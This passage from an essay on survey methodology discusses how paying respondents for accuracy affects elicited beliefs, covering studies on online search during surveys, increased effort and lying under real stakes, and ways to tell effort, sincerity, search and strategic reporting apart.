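A survey in Germany shows how payment can improve answers without improving the measurement of what people already believed. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2019) describes the survey, in which 3,696 people answered online questions about population averages. Some could earn an extra reward, worth about 33 cents, if their answer was "roughly correct".

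The reward made people take longer to estimate average monthly earnings but didn't make their answers more accurate. It did improve accuracy for average public spending per school student, where the middle 80% of unpaid guesses ran from €50 to €15,000 and the true figure was €7,400.

The school-spending figure was easier to find online than the earnings averages, which Grewenig and colleagues had calculated themselves. With the reward, more people gave the exact spending figures that appeared at the top of search results. In another survey of over 4,000 people, the researchers encouraged some respondents to use a search engine, without paying them for accuracy, and the answers improved by a similar amount. Stressing that a correct answer mattered to the researchers had no effect.

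The improvement persisted in a follow-up without rewards about two weeks later, apparently because people had learned the figure. They were also more confident about it, so if the survey had asked for a range, the bonus would probably have produced narrower ranges that contained the truth more often. A researcher might then conclude that payment had improved people's calibration, when it had led them to look up the answer online.

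Grewenig and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude from the earnings questions that unpaid answers contain no reporting bias. Few people have a reason to misstate average earnings, so the result is weak evidence about questions where they do. Extra effort also helps only if people have relevant knowledge to draw on. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, describe a study in which payment raised the number of list items people could recall from 9.8 to 12.0, but the number they could recognise only from 15.8 to 16.3.

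Searching is less likely to explain the inflation results. In the follow-up survey by Drobot and colleagues, 15% of the bonus group said they had consulted a source, compared with 8% of the Flat group. If the main survey had a similar difference, searching could account for the whole 3.4-point fall in the mean only if those extra searchers would otherwise have forecast about 50% inflation, on average. People may not admit to searching, though. In their second wave, Rholes and Wabitsch recorded whether and for how long respondents left the forecasting page, which is a better check than asking.

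Whether looking up answers is a problem depends on the survey's purpose. A researcher who wants to know what voters believe about school spending needs the beliefs they held before the survey, but one who wants the best available estimate of next year's inflation may be glad that respondents did some research.

### More careful reading and more lying

Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing It All Back Home*, show that the same payment can make people both more careful and less honest. They gave 3,000 adults, recruited to represent the US population, a reasoning test and a game in which nobody could check the answers. Two thousand had a one in ten chance of receiving their winnings. The other thousand read that the game's bonuses were imaginary and read nothing about bonuses for the reasoning test.

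When real money was at stake, people spent 32% to 49% longer on each word of the instructions. They also solved an average of about half a puzzle more, out of nine.

In the game, participants thought of a number from 1 to 10, saw a random number and reported whether the two matched. Reporting a match was worth $20, and reporting no match was worth $10. About 10% should have matched by chance, but 18.6% claimed a match when the money was imaginary and 31.4% did when it was real. Assuming everyone with a real match reported it, about 10% of those without a match lied when the money was imaginary, and about 24% lied when it was real.

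Predictions of a group's average are much safer, but surveys often ask about things nobody can check, such as whether a respondent looked up the answer. Researchers should tell respondents that answers to those questions don't affect the bonus, as Drobot's team did.

Payment may matter less when a survey already works well. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, in *Incentives in surveys*, used the Bayesian truth serum to reward answers about health and well-being. The rewards made no difference when the questions had no default answers. When the researchers added defaults to bias responses, the rewards reduced the bias in some of the well-being questions by getting people to put in more effort, but not in the health questions. A researcher who uses sliders could remove the default starting position before paying bonuses.

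### Telling effort, sincerity, search and strategy apart

A bonus can lead people to think harder, stop saying things they don't believe, search online for the answer, or tailor their answers to the scoring formula. All four effects can move the average answer in the same direction, but they should differ in other ways.

| Effect of the bonus | What a researcher should observe |
|---|---|
| Effort | People take longer, and nearby unpaid answers improve too, but only on subjects they know something about |
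| Sincerity | Answers change mainly on questions where people have a side to defend, and their private bets already match the paid answers |
| Search | Only facts that are available online improve, answers match the top search results, and the gain lasts after payment stops |
| Strategic reporting | Answers change when the formula changes, even if the expected pay and the question stay the same |

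By these standards, the better estimates of past inflation suggest that respondents tried harder, though looking up answers could have helped. The German school-spending results clearly suggest that respondents looked up answers. Nobody has yet varied the bonus formula in a way that would show whether the partisan gap reflects sincere answers or strategic reporting, or whether the learning rate reflects actual learning or strategic reporting.

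The experiment proposed earlier, which would compare a flat fee, the interval score and the most likely interval rule, could help distinguish sincere answers from answers shaped by the bonus if it covered both neutral and politically charged questions. Respondents couldn't look up the group averages if the survey results were still unpublished. If bonuses make people more sincere, their ranges on the political questions should shift under both scoring rules compared with the flat fee. If people are instead adjusting their answers to suit the payment formula, the width of their ranges on neutral questions should also differ between the two rules, in the direction the mathematics predicts.
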